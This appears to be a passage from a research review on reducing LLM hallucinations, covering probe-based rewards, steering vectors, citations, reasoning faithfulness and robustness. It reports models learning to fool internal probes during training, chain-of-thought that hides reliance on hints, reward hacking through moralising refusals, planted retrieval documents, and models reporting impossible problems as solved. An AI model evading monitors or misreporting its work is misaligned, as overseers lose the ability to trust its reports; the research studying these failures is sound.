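Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a web post about the paper, gives the second figure for the untrained model as 24.9 rather than 26. With either figure, letting probes interrupt the untrained model achieved more than half of the reduction. Reinforcement learning added about 25 points. Running the trained model without the probes would give only the 10-point reduction.

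Fine-tuning on examples worked less well, at 39%, though Prasad and colleagues ran it only once. They added this comparison after outside readers asked for it.

The largest share, the 35 points, is also the hardest to interpret. Correcting an early error can prevent later claims from building on it, and reading its own retractions may make the model more cautious. The model made fewer claims, about 59 per answer instead of 64, but this explains little of the improvement, because the share of claims that were false and unresolved also fell, from 27.6% to 12.5%. None of the comparisons inserted passages after randomly chosen claims or simply told Gemma to be careful, so it is unclear how much of the 35 points depends on the probes having picked the right claims.

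The directly resolved claims include retracted ones. In an average answer, the detector caught 5.4 of the 9.6 false claims, and the passages corrected 1.2 of them and retracted 1.9. A retraction leaves the false claim in the answer, followed by a warning, so retractions reduce the severity of hallucinations more than their number.

The passages also disputed 0.9 true claims per answer. Untrained Gemma kept more than a third of the true claims that the detector wrongly flagged, but the trained model almost never did, presumably because training did not reward keeping a claim. Nearly every false alarm therefore now adds an error. This did little harm here because 85% of the alarms were correct. At the measured success rates, the direct repairs outnumber the new errors only while more than about 63% of alarms are correct, and the share of correct alarms falls as models hallucinate less.

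Some of the new errors are serious. In one answer, the model invented facts about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a landmark American tax case, and the inserted passage then wrongly stated that the case did not exist. In about 3% of answers, a bad passage disrupted the rest of the text. For example, one passage wrongly stated that another real case did not exist, and as a result the model kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

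Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the labels used to train the probes and also graded the final test. If Gemini consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the probes will have learned the same mistake, and the test will count that mistake as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand but give no error rate. Gemini's grading could also be lenient. One answer about cardiac arrest illustrated blood loss with an invented car crash at a particular motorway exit. The crash was replaced with a general remark about bleeding and dehydration, and Gemini graded the error as fixed.

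The trained model's other abilities changed little. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed close to the original model's, and the largest drop was from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In a blind comparison of 999 pairs of answers without inserted passages, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

### The risk of training against a probe

A probe's reading is a proxy for truth, and training can raise the reading without making the text more accurate. The model's activations can change so that the same false sentence no longer triggers the probe, or the model can learn to write inaccurate text that the probe rates highly.

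Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a later Goodfire paper, separate the two mathematically. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes text y, g(y) the probe's score for it, and ∇ the change in a quantity as training adjusts the parameters. Then

∇(average score) = average of g(y) × ∇ log p(y) + average of ∇g(y).

The first term changes which texts the model writes. The second changes how the probe scores the same text, and training can disable the probe through this term.

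Prasad and colleagues removed the second term by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The copy processes the trained model's text, and its parameters never change, so g(y) is fixed for any given text. The model can still learn to write text that fools the probe. To partly protect against this, the system also evaluated the passages' form and penalised the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

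Three results suggest that the signal still worked after 360 steps of training. The share of caught hallucinations that the model corrected or retracted rose from 17% to 52% as measured by Gemini, which played no part in the rewards, so the gains were not confined to the probes' own scores. The reward probes also remained useful for choosing among 32 passages, and they worked equally well on the trained model's activations and the frozen copy's, with about 55% of caught hallucinations resolved in both cases. The detector caught 61% of the trained model's hallucinations, compared with 62% before training, but this is weaker evidence because the rewards didn't use the detector's scores.

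Goodfire concludes that changing the model's behaviour was far easier than changing its representations. Prasad and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, where they say longer training might still teach the model to evade the probes.

Fel and colleagues' experiments support both the precaution and the warning, although they tested behaviours other than hallucination. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B had to solve arithmetic puzzles without opening a file that contained the target. Ordinary training made it open the file every time, but penalties based on a probe almost eliminated this. When training could act on the activations through the probe's score, the original probe's accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to chance. When the score served only as a reward, accuracy fell only to 0.87 to 0.90. A newly trained probe recovered the signal in every case, so the information was still present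 in a different form.

They then trained two older models (7 and 8 billion parameters) not to give harmful answers. Within 50 updates, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to about 0.6 when gradients passed through the probe, but only to about 0.85 when the probe supplied a reward. After 400 updates with gradients passing through the probe, one model's probe had an AUROC of 0.30, meaning it usually rated harmful answers as safer than harmless ones.

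A frozen copy solved the problem only temporarily. With longer training, the models produced long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored well but were unhelpful. A model trained too long against hallucination probes might similarly retract nearly every claim it makes.

No outside group appears to have replicated the hallucination result, and nobody seems to have tested it on a larger model. Fel and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, but with a different method, to reduce excessive agreement with users. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026), from another group, describes a related way to train agents that answer from retrieved documents. It bases the reward on the strength of attention heads' outputs and also keeps the scorer frozen during training.

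### Persona vectors

Another way to use internal signals is to change a model's activations during training. In 2025, researchers working with Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, such as a tendency to flatter users or make things up. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a technical book on post-training, the method can automatically find the vector for a trait from a written description.

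Given answers that show the trait and answers that don't, a common way to obtain a direction is to subtract their average activations:

v = average over hallucinated answers − average over other answers.

Different layers give different vectors, and the method keeps the one with the strongest steering effect. A developer can then monitor a model by measuring how far its activations lie along that vector.

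The same measurement can screen training data. The developer passes each example through the model and inspects or removes those that score highest. This requires the trait to be visible in individual examples, and sometimes it isn't. Fel and colleagues studied preference data that made OLMo 3 7B, an open model, more prone to agree with users who wrongly corrected it. A language model classified fewer than 1% of the examples as sycophantic. Removing 30,000 response pairs selected using a sycophancy direction reduced the behaviour only slightly. Nobody knows whether data that encourage hallucination are equally hard to screen.

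Preventative steering adds a multiple of the unwanted direction during fine-tuning. If the training examples contain false claims stated confidently, training would normally change the model's weights so that it produces such claims. When the added vector already pushes the model towards making things up, the weights don't have to change as much to fit the examples. The developer removes the vector after training, which should leave a model that has learned the rest of the data without learning to make things up.

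In *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) applied the method to teaching a model new facts and looked for side effects when the training data were harmless. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* that Chen and Arditi recommend the method over subtracting the vector while the model runs, because it better preserves general ability. Tang and colleagues' own audit is much less encouraging about hallucination. They fine-tuned three open models on data that instil the trait, with steering strengths from 0 to 3, and measured how strongly the answers expressed it and how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety test.

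| Model | Hallucination trait, strength 3 | Harmful compliance, no steering | Harmful compliance, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Moderate steering hardly prevented the trait. At strengths up to 1.25, the trait score stayed above 96% for every model, and even the strongest setting left most of the trait in place. Compliance with harmful requests fell much more, although the vector was supposed to represent hallucination. This would fit Gao and colleagues' suggestion that inventing answers and following harmful instructions both reflect a general tendency to comply. A developer who checked only general ability would miss this large drop in compliance, since MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 points within any series of tests.

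The side effect was helpful in this experiment, but some safety scores got worse with the sycophancy vector. Each result comes from a single run. Tang and colleagues chose the layer for the 14-billion-parameter model by scaling up from the smaller model, so another layer might have worked better.

Tang and colleagues also tried subtracting the vectors while the models ran, without fine-tuning them. Both traits then appeared less than 6% of the time in all three models, though their starting rates were only 4% to 34%. Subtracting the hallucination vector at full strength also cut the coherence of Llama's answers to 40%.

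## Explanations and citations that help users catch errors

After Prasad and colleagues' training, about one claim in eight was still false and unresolved, so readers would have to catch these errors themselves. Showing readers what an answer is based on can help them do this, which makes the errors less severe but doesn't reduce their number. It can also make a false answer more convincing.

Systems show readers these grounds in four main forms.

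| What the reader sees | What the reader can check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A written rationale | Whether the facts and steps fit together | A fluent argument can defend a false answer |
| A citation | Whether the source supports the claim | Readers may trust a link without opening it |
| Highlighted doubtful passages | The marked claims, before any others | Unmarked text looks as if someone has verified it |
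| A stated confidence level | Whether the answer needs checking at all | The figure may be too high, and it doesn't show which part is doubtful |

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each of eight questions, participants saw a response from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Some responses had a one-paragraph explanation, some had three links to sources, some had both, and some had neither. The researchers prepared the responses in advance with commercial chatbots, and the links led to real, relevant pages.

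| Theta's response | Participants who agreed when Theta was right | Participants who agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without an explanation or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more than with right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the differences between rows are more informative. An explanation raised agreement whether or not Theta was right. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10 points, but adding an explanation reversed most of that drop.

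If people behaved the same way with a more accurate model, developers who added an explanation to the sources would get more correct final answers from readers than with sources alone, as long as the model was right more than 57% of the time. Nearly every current product would pass that mark on ordinary questions. But readers would also accept more of the model's errors.

Some explanations contained contradictions that could help readers spot a wrong answer. For the Brazil question, the wrong answer was "yes", but the explanation gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which is roughly half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this. Participants agreed with 69.7% of those three answers, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The comparison rests on only three questions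 with contradictions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. If the difference holds up, readers will lose a useful warning sign as models become more coherent.

In a smaller experiment, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared different kinds of explanation. High-school graduates judged a model's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correct judgements.

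| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People accepted 54.0% of wrong answers when shown the full reasoning and 54.2% when shown no explanation. The abstract claims that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether they are right or wrong, but these figures don't support that for wrong answers. Presenting arguments on both sides looks promising, since acceptance of wrong answers fell to 46.9%. However, each figure comes from about 100 judgements, so the drop from 54.2% amounts to about seven judgements and could easily be chance.

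Explanations can also help. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust someone or something, and a model's explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. But this overall gain doesn't show whether the explanations helped people reject wrong answers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

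### Plausible and faithful rationales

A rationale is plausible if it convinces its reader, and faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) takes this definition of faithfulness from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020).

Readers are poor judges of whether an explanation shows how an AI reached its answer. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments that a different model had written afterwards to defend the answer, but only 56.5% of the time for the reasoning that the answering model had produced.

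Many recent models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before answering, but this reasoning may not be faithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the chain as faithful when the question affects the answer through the written steps, and unfaithful when the question affects the answer directly and the steps have no effect on it.

- They put a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested wrong answer, and see whether the model follows it without mentioning it.
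- They insert mistakes into the steps, or replace the steps with meaningless tokens. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on them. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists both versions.
- They change the factor that the reasoning called decisive and check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies, a test that *Position* (2026) sets out.

The reasoning a model writes out often doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. According to the review in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), studies from 2023 and 2025 found that models frequently used a hint without mentioning it, and a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues found that models often keep writing "reasoning" long after they have settled on an answer. Written steps tend to be more faithful when the model needs them to solve the problem. Planted hints are an artificial test,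 but *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work that found frequent unfaithfulness in natural settings too. The evidence on model size conflicts. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports more doubts about larger models, while *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* describes them as generally more faithful.

A faithful rationale can still lead to a false answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between its measures of faithfulness and whether answers were correct. Answers did tend to be more uncertain when they depended on steps that shouldn't have mattered, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80.

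Someone who wants to know when the bridge opened therefore needs a rationale with facts they can look up more than a faithful one. Faithfulness matters more when the reader wants to know whether the model guessed or followed a misleading hint. This is hard to find out with the leading commercial models because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries instead of the original reasoning, as Palod and colleagues note.

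### Training a model to cite what it used

Citations raise a similar problem, because a passage can support a claim or influence the model without doing both. In *SelfCite*, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to cite the passages that influenced it, using the model's own probabilities instead of human labels.

The system numbers the sentences of a document, and the model cites them by number after each statement in its answer. The system then scores each citation in three steps.

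1. It computes the probability of the statement given the whole document.
2. It removes the cited sentences and computes the probability again. A large drop means the model needed them.
3. It keeps only the cited sentences and computes the probability once more. If the probability holds up, those sentences were enough.

The reward adds the drop and the hold, both measured in logarithms:

reward = [log p(whole) − log p(without cited)] + [log p(only cited) − log p(whole)]
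= log p(only cited) − log p(without cited).

Chuang's doctoral thesis, *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), gives the example of a statement about why cacti have spines. The statement's probability is 0.97 with the whole document, 0.01 without the cited sentence and 0.98 with only that sentence, so the reward is ln(0.98/0.01), or about 4.6. If the model had cited an irrelevant sentence instead, the probability might be 0.97 without that sentence and 0.01 with only that sentence, for a reward of about −4.6.

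For each statement, the system samples ten candidate citations and keeps the one with the highest reward. Chuang and colleagues trained the model to prefer these citations, using pairs from 2,000 questions with the best citations marked as preferred and the original ones as rejected. The best citations tended to be slightly longer, so the model could have learned just to cite more. To prevent this, they added random nearby sentences to the shorter rejected citations. On one test set, the model's F1 was 64.1 before training, 71.5 after training with this precaution, and 60.5 after training without it.

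Across five test sets, training raised the average F1 of an 8-billion-parameter model from 73.8 to 77.9, as judged by GPT-4o. Also choosing the best of ten candidates raised it to 79.1. Anthropic's Claude Citations service, which runs on a model that is probably much larger, scored 81.3. Chuang also tried rewarding citations that a separate classifier judged to support the statement, but the average F1 reached only 75.0, even though the test measures support.

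Training hardly improved the correctness of the answers, which scored 69.6 before and 69.8 after. The reward also doesn't measure whether the document is right. If the model can already state a fact without the document, removing the supporting sentence barely lowers the statement's probability, so a good citation gets little reward.

Citing the text that influenced the model can still expose a mistake. Suppose one sentence in a document says that a bridge opened in 1931, another says that it got a toll house in 1932, and the model writes that the bridge opened in 1932. Neither sentence supports that claim, but the one about the toll house probably caused it. A reader who follows a citation to that sentence will quickly see that the model confused the two dates.

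*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that users of several chatbots seldom looked at the references. ChatGPT's users looked most often, hovering over about 22% of references and clicking on about 12%. Yet users were highly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate. Links can therefore make claims seem more credible even when the linked sources don't support them. HalluHard, a benchmark that requires citations, shows that cited answers still contain many errors. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches each claim with its evidence, and found that the interface lowered users' trust but not their reliance on the answers.

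### Highlights and confidence levels

Highlights direct readers to particular claims, but their accuracy depends on the detector. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a detector's highlights overlapped 74.9% of the false passages that people had marked. GPT-5.4 classified 64% of the misses as human labeling errors, so the detector may have found close to 90% of the passages that were actually false.

The false passages left unmarked are especially dangerous because they look safe. *SpanUQ* (2026), which introduces a detector of this kind, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. Like semantic entropy, the detector is weakest on false claims that a model repeats in every sample. An interface should at least avoid green ticks or anything else that implies verification.

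Highlighting has had mixed results with users. *PaperTrail* cites one laboratory study in which highlighting helped people catch errors. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested three measures on law-school admission questions and numerical estimates: highlighting uncertain words, showing a standing disclaimer and removing the direct answer. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but, according to Palod and colleagues, did not make people better at relying on the model only when it was right. Highlighting uncertain words or withholding the answer also often slowed people down.

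A confidence level gives readers even less help in catching errors. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), whose work on older AI systems Palod and colleagues summarise, found that confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions. Even when scores of 80% are well calibrated, they don't show readers which fifth of the answers are wrong.

The confidence a model reports often isn't well calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared a model's confidence in the same answer when the prompt presented it as the model's own and as the user's. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asked models for an answer, a confidence level and a decision to commit or abstain, and found that confidence tracked the decision more closely than it tracked whether the answer was correct.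 *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) warns that a confidence threshold set with one prompt may not hold with another, so a developer who displays confidence has to test it with the prompt the product uses.

### The cost of checking

In Kim and colleagues' data, participants opened a source in only 26% of the cases that offered one, and 189 of the 308 never did. They spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they didn't, which gives a rough idea of how long checking takes. When Theta was wrong, 37.0% of those who opened a source gave the right answer, compared with 24.2% of those who didn't. Even with accurate sources open, most people gave Theta's wrong answer. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the 13-point difference may be because more careful people were more likely to click.

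Taken at face value, these figures mean that checking adds about a minute per answer and catches about 13 more of every 100 wrong answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. Checking them all would take about 17 hours and catch six extra errors, or more than two and a half hours per extra error. If a detector flagged 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, users would have only 135 answers to check. That would take a little over two hours and catch about five extra errors, or 27 minutes each. Spending that long to catch a wrong dosage is reasonable, but it is far too long for a trivia question.

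Better interfaces may make checking easier. For *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people read long answers and found that they often struggled to decide what to doubt. In unfamiliar subjects, people tended to distrust the whole text instead of particular claims. The researchers then built a system that ranks the doubtful passages, explains the concern about each and suggests what to do about it. Eighteen people used it to check long answers when they could do only a limited amount of verification, and they worked more efficiently and with less effort than with confidence cues alone. The sample was small, but both versions marked uncertainty, so the gain came from helping readers decide what to check and how.

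## Keeping answers stable under rewording, false premises and misleading documents

A more robust model would make fewer errors for readers to catch. A robust model gives the same correct answer to a factual question however the question is worded. It also points out a false premise instead of answering as if it were true, and irrelevant or misleading documents don't cause it to make errors.

### Stable answers and correct answers

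*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, scores chatbots separately on consistency and factuality. It counts a chatbot as consistent if its answer stays materially the same over time and when people ask in different ways. Full Fact's staff put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks and found a handful of clear failures of consistency, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

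The table shows why the two scores differ. Four invented models answer the bridge question in five wordings, and the right answer is 1931.

| Answers to the five wordings | Pairs of answers that agree | Answers that are right | Right in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 five times | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| 1932 five times | 100% | 0% | No |
| 1931 four times, 1929 once | 60% | 80% | No |
| 1931 three times, 1932 twice | 40% | 60% | No |

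The model that always answers 1932 is perfectly consistent but always wrong. The last column, the strictest measure, gives the share of test questions that a model gets right in every wording. Adding wordings can lower that share but never raise it.

Artificial Analysis measures stability alone in AA-Symmetry, a test for models that choose from a fixed list of options. The test moves or rewords the options, or negates the question. A question scores 0 if the model's most probable option changes between versions. Otherwise the score is

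1 − (highest r − lowest r), where r = (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K).

Here p is the probability of the chosen option and K is the number of options. With four options and a probability that varies between 0.70 and 0.85, r varies between 0.60 and 0.80, so the score is 0.80. A model that picks the same wrong option with the same probability every time scores 1.

### Rewording the question

Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, looked for natural rewordings that make a model hallucinate. For example, they reworded "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" as "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" They started from 347 multiple-choice questions for which all seven models favoured the right option. They counted a model as failing on a question if, at least once in 30 attempts, it chose a wrong option and then gave a false or unfaithful explanation.

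| Model | Failures, original wording | Failures, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 48.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.5% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.2% | 36.9% |

Two small commercial models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 Nano, failed on fewer than 10% of the original questions in most subjects, and rewording the questions usually raised the failure rate by at least 20 percentage points. The effect was smaller in some subjects that depend on recalling facts, such as law, than in those that require reasoning. The rewordings that caused failures tended to be longer than the originals and to use more varied vocabulary.

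These rates count a question as failed if at least one of 30 attempts failed, so they can overstate the risk in a single answer. Qwen's 10.2% could mean an average risk of about 0.4% per attempt, if every question was equally risky, or 10.2%, if the same questions failed every time.

Some of the rewordings also changed the question. A language model checked each one for equivalence, but of a sample it had passed, one human reviewer accepted only 77% and another 68%. If only 68% of all the passed rewordings were valid, and failures on the rest were not counted, Qwen's failure rate would drop from 36.9% to about 25%, still well above the 10.2% on the original wording. Llama 3 8B's rate would drop to about 55%, below its rate on the original wording. This correction is harsh, because some of the excluded questions would have failed anyway, but it leaves the Qwen result much more secure than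 the Llama 3 8B result.

Rewording can also make a model less faithful to a document. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) reworded only the question, not the supplied documents. They used long financial documents, documents on general topics, and deliberately false documents. The table gives the share of faithful answers from four of the five closed models before and after rewording by a search method adapted from *SECA*.

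| Model | Financial documents | General topics | Deliberately false documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 96% → 82% | 100% → 90% | 92% → 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 94% → 72% | 100% → 76% | 72% → 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% → 84% | 100% → 86% | 86% → 48% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 98% → 46% | 100% → 60% | 82% → 36% |

Three of the four models fell furthest in the last column, including GPT-5-mini, whose 50-point fall the abstract highlights. The fourth, MiniMax M2.1, fell furthest on financial documents, by 52 points. The last column is also the hardest to interpret, because a model that becomes less faithful to a false document may be giving the true answer more often.

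Sharma and colleagues also counted abstentions as unfaithful answers. In the tests of closed models, about 23% of failures involved refusing, hedging or claiming that the information was missing, 11% to 20% involved unsupported content, and 29% to 36% involved faulty reasoning from correct evidence (a failure could fall into several categories). Rewording therefore disrupts answers, but it increases hallucination less than it reduces faithfulness.

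The researchers found no general link between a model's size and its resistance to rewording. But they mostly tested small, fast models that don't reason at length before answering, and they leave open whether larger reasoning models fail in the same way. Liang and colleagues didn't test reasoning models either.

### Training for stable answers

Consistency training penalises a model for giving different answers to equivalent questions. The developer collects several wordings of each question, compares the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers, and minimises

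loss = error on known answers + λ × average disagreement between wordings.

The factor λ sets the weight given to agreement. Since the disagreement term doesn't use the right answer, developers can compute it for unlabelled questions, but it can't show whether 1931 or 1932 is correct. A model that answered 1931 three times and 1932 twice could remove the whole penalty by answering 1932 every time.

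Adversarial training does use the right answer. For each question, the developer searches for the wording on which the model does worst and trains on that one:

minimise the average, over questions, of the highest loss over their wordings.

Suppose the model gives the correct answer, 1931, a probability of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 under three wordings of a question. The usual loss, −ln p, is then 0.22, 0.36 and 1.61. Ordinary training on all three wordings would minimise the average loss, 0.73, whereas adversarial training concentrates on the third wording, which has the highest loss. Adversarial training takes more computing because the worst wording changes as the model learns. It also depends heavily on the equivalence check. If about a third of the wordings that the search finds mean something else, as one of Liang and colleagues' annotators judged, the model will learn wrong answers to valid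 questions.

Neither *SECA* nor the study of fixed documents trained a model on its rewordings, so their results measure the problem but not how much such training would reduce it. Sharma and colleagues name two defences for later study, adversarial training and rewriting each question into a standard form before giving it to the model.

A developer can also leave the model unchanged, ask it each question in several wordings, and withhold the answer if the responses differ. This extends the two-answer method that Kalai and colleagues tested and, like that method, misses errors that the model repeats across wordings. Among the four invented models, it would withhold all ten answers from the two inconsistent models, including seven correct ones.

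### Questions with a false premise

Some questions have no correct answer as worded because they assume something false. For example, if a bridge opened on time, a model that explains why it opened two years late is hallucinating.

BullshitBench tests an extreme form of this problem. Its creator is Peter Gostev of Arena, a company that compares AI models. The current version has 100 nonsensical questions that use real terminology from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. One example, quoted in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026), asks how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention over the next two quarters.

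Three language models grade each response as clear pushback, partial recognition (the response flags a problem but still engages with the premise) or accepted nonsense. Arena averages the three grades and ranks models by their share of clear pushback. Across 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the share ranged from 2% for GPT-4o mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qwen 3.5, an open model from Alibaba, scored 78%, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each scored 48%.

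More reasoning often didn't help, and in several model families it lowered the score. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra computation to construct an answer. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 pushed back on about 45% of the questions, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation, on about 35%. That difference is only ten questions and could partly be chance, but chance is less likely to explain the same pattern in several model families.

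A model that doesn't push back on a flawed question may still have noticed the flaw. According to the full title of *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), models can notice that a problem is impossible "yet still report it as solved". Better detection alone would not fix the answer in such a case.

*AbstentionBench* covers a wider range of questions that call for abstention, including ones with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets and found that making models larger did little to help them abstain. Arena, by contrast, found that larger models tended to be better at rejecting nonsense, but with large exceptions. DeepSeek V3.2, which has 685 billion parameters, scored 13%, far below Qwen 3.5, which has 397 billion.

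BullshitBench has weaknesses as a measure of hallucination. All 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected every question would score 100%. The three judges agree with one another about 80% of the time, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also the top scorer. *BullshitBench v2*, an independent blog post, argues that the grading confuses detecting nonsense with a style of response. A model that warns the user about the flaw but then tries to help can lose credit. These objections could explain small differences between models, but a gap of more than 40 points is harder to explain this way.

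Tests that use false-premise questions need to include answerable ones too. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a language model that runs on users' own devices. The model invented answers to 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions, compared with about 26% for a Gemma model, 13% for a Llama model and 7% for a Ministral model. It wrongly declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions. The model therefore had specific trouble recognising false premises, and its developers could make it much more cautious before it became annoying to use.

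### Objections that readers miss

People often mention a false belief while asking for something else. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, respond to this in five languages. It inserted false statements into requests from a student looking for study material or a professor looking for papers. The models challenged these statements less often than when asked directly whether they were true, so they sometimes failed to challenge statements they could recognize as false. They also challenged a statement less when the user attributed it to a textbook than when the user attributed it to a friend.

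Overall, 65.3% of the replies to these requests contained some pushback. But 29.4% of all replies mixed it with praise or agreement, so only about 36% objected without also affirming the statement. Most mixed replies affirmed first and objected later. In an experiment with 300 people, such ambiguous replies could fail to correct the misconception. A benchmark that counts any objection as a success would count these replies as successes too.

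A system can guard against false premises by extracting the assumptions in a question and checking each one before answering, but this helps only if the checks are accurate. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) finds that weak checking makes general question answering worse.

Like a hallucination detector, a false-premise checker can raise mostly false alarms when false premises are rare. If 20 of 1,000 questions contain a false premise, a checker that catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the sound questions will flag 16 questions correctly and 49 wrongly.

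*Judge Before Answer* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train vision-language models to identify and reject false premises, with an additional reward for coherent reasoning. Its dataset also includes questions with true premises, without which a model could earn full marks by rejecting everything.

Arena's results are consistent with a large effect from training. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 43%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored up to 79%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91%. Arena infers that specific training choices caused the improvement, and Gostev speculates much the same. Neither compared two versions of a model that differed only in that training.

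### How retrieved documents mislead a model

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that web search roughly halved one leading model's hallucination rate on HalluHard. But retrieval also exposes a model to errors in the documents it retrieves.

1. It splits a collection of documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
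2. It converts the question into a similar list and finds the passages whose lists are closest.
3. It puts those passages into the prompt, next to the question.
4. The model writes an answer using the passages, its stored knowledge or both.

Closeness in the second step measures how similar the topics are, not whether a passage is true or answers the question. An irrelevant passage about the bridge's toll house, which opened in 1932, may rank above one that gives the bridge's own date, and it contains a year the model could mistake for the answer. When passages give conflicting dates for the bridge, the model has to choose between 1931 and 1932 and may not tell the reader that the sources disagree. A planted passage can be worse, because its author can write it to resemble the expected question and add that all other sources are out of date.

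Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers steered a system's answers by planting false documents in its collection. They also cite a study in which even small errors, such as typos, made retrieval less effective.

In their own tests, when the question kept its original wording, GPT-5-chat followed the deliberately false document 92% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B did so 53% of the time. The test counts following the document as success, but if an attacker had planted the document, GPT-5-chat would be the more vulnerable of the two. Resistance to false documents and faithfulness to true ones therefore need separate measurements.

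Training with noisy documents is meant to teach a model to tell helpful passages from unhelpful ones. The developer adds unhelpful passages to the training prompts and rewards the response a careful reader would give.

| Passages in the prompt | Response to reward |
|---|---|
| One gives 1931, four describe other bridges | 1931 |
| All five describe other bridges | The documents don't say |
| Three give 1931, one gives 1932 | 1931, with a note that one source disagrees |
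| One gives 1932, but the model has learned 1931 | Depends on whether the task is to report the document or the fact |

This training can do harm in the case shown in the last row. A model given many false documents during training may learn to rely on its memory instead. It would then ignore a newer document that corrects an outdated fact, even though correcting outdated facts is one of the main reasons for using retrieval.

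### Answering from each document separately

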